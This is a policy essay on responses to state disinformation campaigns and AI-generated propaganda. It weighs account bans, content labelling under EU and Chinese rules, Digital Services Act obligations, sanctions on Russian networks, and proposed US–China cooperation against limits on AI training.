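Some of the operations that Jankowicz describes barely depend on AI. American prosecutors alleged in 2024 that the Russian broadcaster RT had secretly sent about $10 million through a media company to popular conservative YouTubers, who were already making the kind of divisive content Russia wanted. A separate network of more than 1,100 X accounts, some over ten years old, repeatedly shares Russian propaganda within a minute of its appearance. A limit on AI training would not affect such operations, but financial investigators and platforms can act against them.

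AI companies' bans on propagandists' accounts already work across borders. The bans would work better if new open-weight models became scarce, because more propagandists would have to use models through accounts that companies can ban, instead of running their own.

Labelling rules are meant to show where content came from. The EU's AI Act requires companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Since September 2025, China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in file data, and its platforms must check for them. A propagandist running their own model can leave out the labels, and a screenshot usually removes the hidden ones. Labels are more useful for helping honest publishers show where their material came from than for catching propagandists.

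Rules for platforms address distribution, which is the hardest stage for most known operations. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Schroeder and colleagues propose adding continuous monitoring for coordinated accounts, with public audits. They argue that platforms may not do this voluntarily because fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. Under their proposal, platforms that refuse would lose access to advertising markets or app stores, but they warn that governments could use such powers to punish platforms selectively.

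Sanctions have had less visible effect. The US Treasury sanctioned the Moscow think tank behind the CopyCop network on 31 December 2024, but CopyCop kept adding websites in 2025. In December 2025, the EU sanctioned John Mark Dougan, who is believed to run the sites. Sanctions can make it harder for operators to travel or receive money, but websites are cheap and Russia protects the people who make them.

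The United States and China could also cooperate on disinformation directly. In *Beyond Accusation*, Dong (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the two countries mostly raise the subject to accuse each other. Dong proposes three steps in the June article:

- Use existing crisis channels to give officials a few hours to check AI-generated material before their governments respond to it.
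- Make the two countries' technical standards for labelling compatible, so that each can trace content made with the other's tools.
- Publish more official records in a form that fact-checkers and AI models can read.

Dong compares the first step with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after one of Khrushchev's messages during the Cuban Missile Crisis took almost twelve hours to receive and decode. This step seems the most practical of the three, especially since the two governments agreed in September to create a channel for AI incidents. They have not said whether it would cover a forged video. A call would help only if officials believed the answer, and a government that had made the forgery could deny it.

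Publishing more official records is riskier because chatbots already often cite state media, and a government could use an archive of official documents to spread its own version of events. Fact-checkers would still need independent sources.

Any wider agreement on disinformation would need the cooperation of states that produce it. Jankowicz describes Chinese campaigns that used fake American voters and fake news sites, as well as several Russian operations. Such states also define disinformation differently. Since 2022, Russia has threatened people with up to 15 years in prison for spreading what it considers false information about its armed forces. A treaty that required governments to suppress disinformation could help Russia justify that law.

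Democracies also disagree. In December 2025 the US government imposed visa bans on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation and on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. It accused all five of promoting censorship of Americans. A treaty on AI training would be easier to define than one on disinformation, because negotiators can count chips and FLOP without agreeing on what is true, but it would do less to reduce propaganda.
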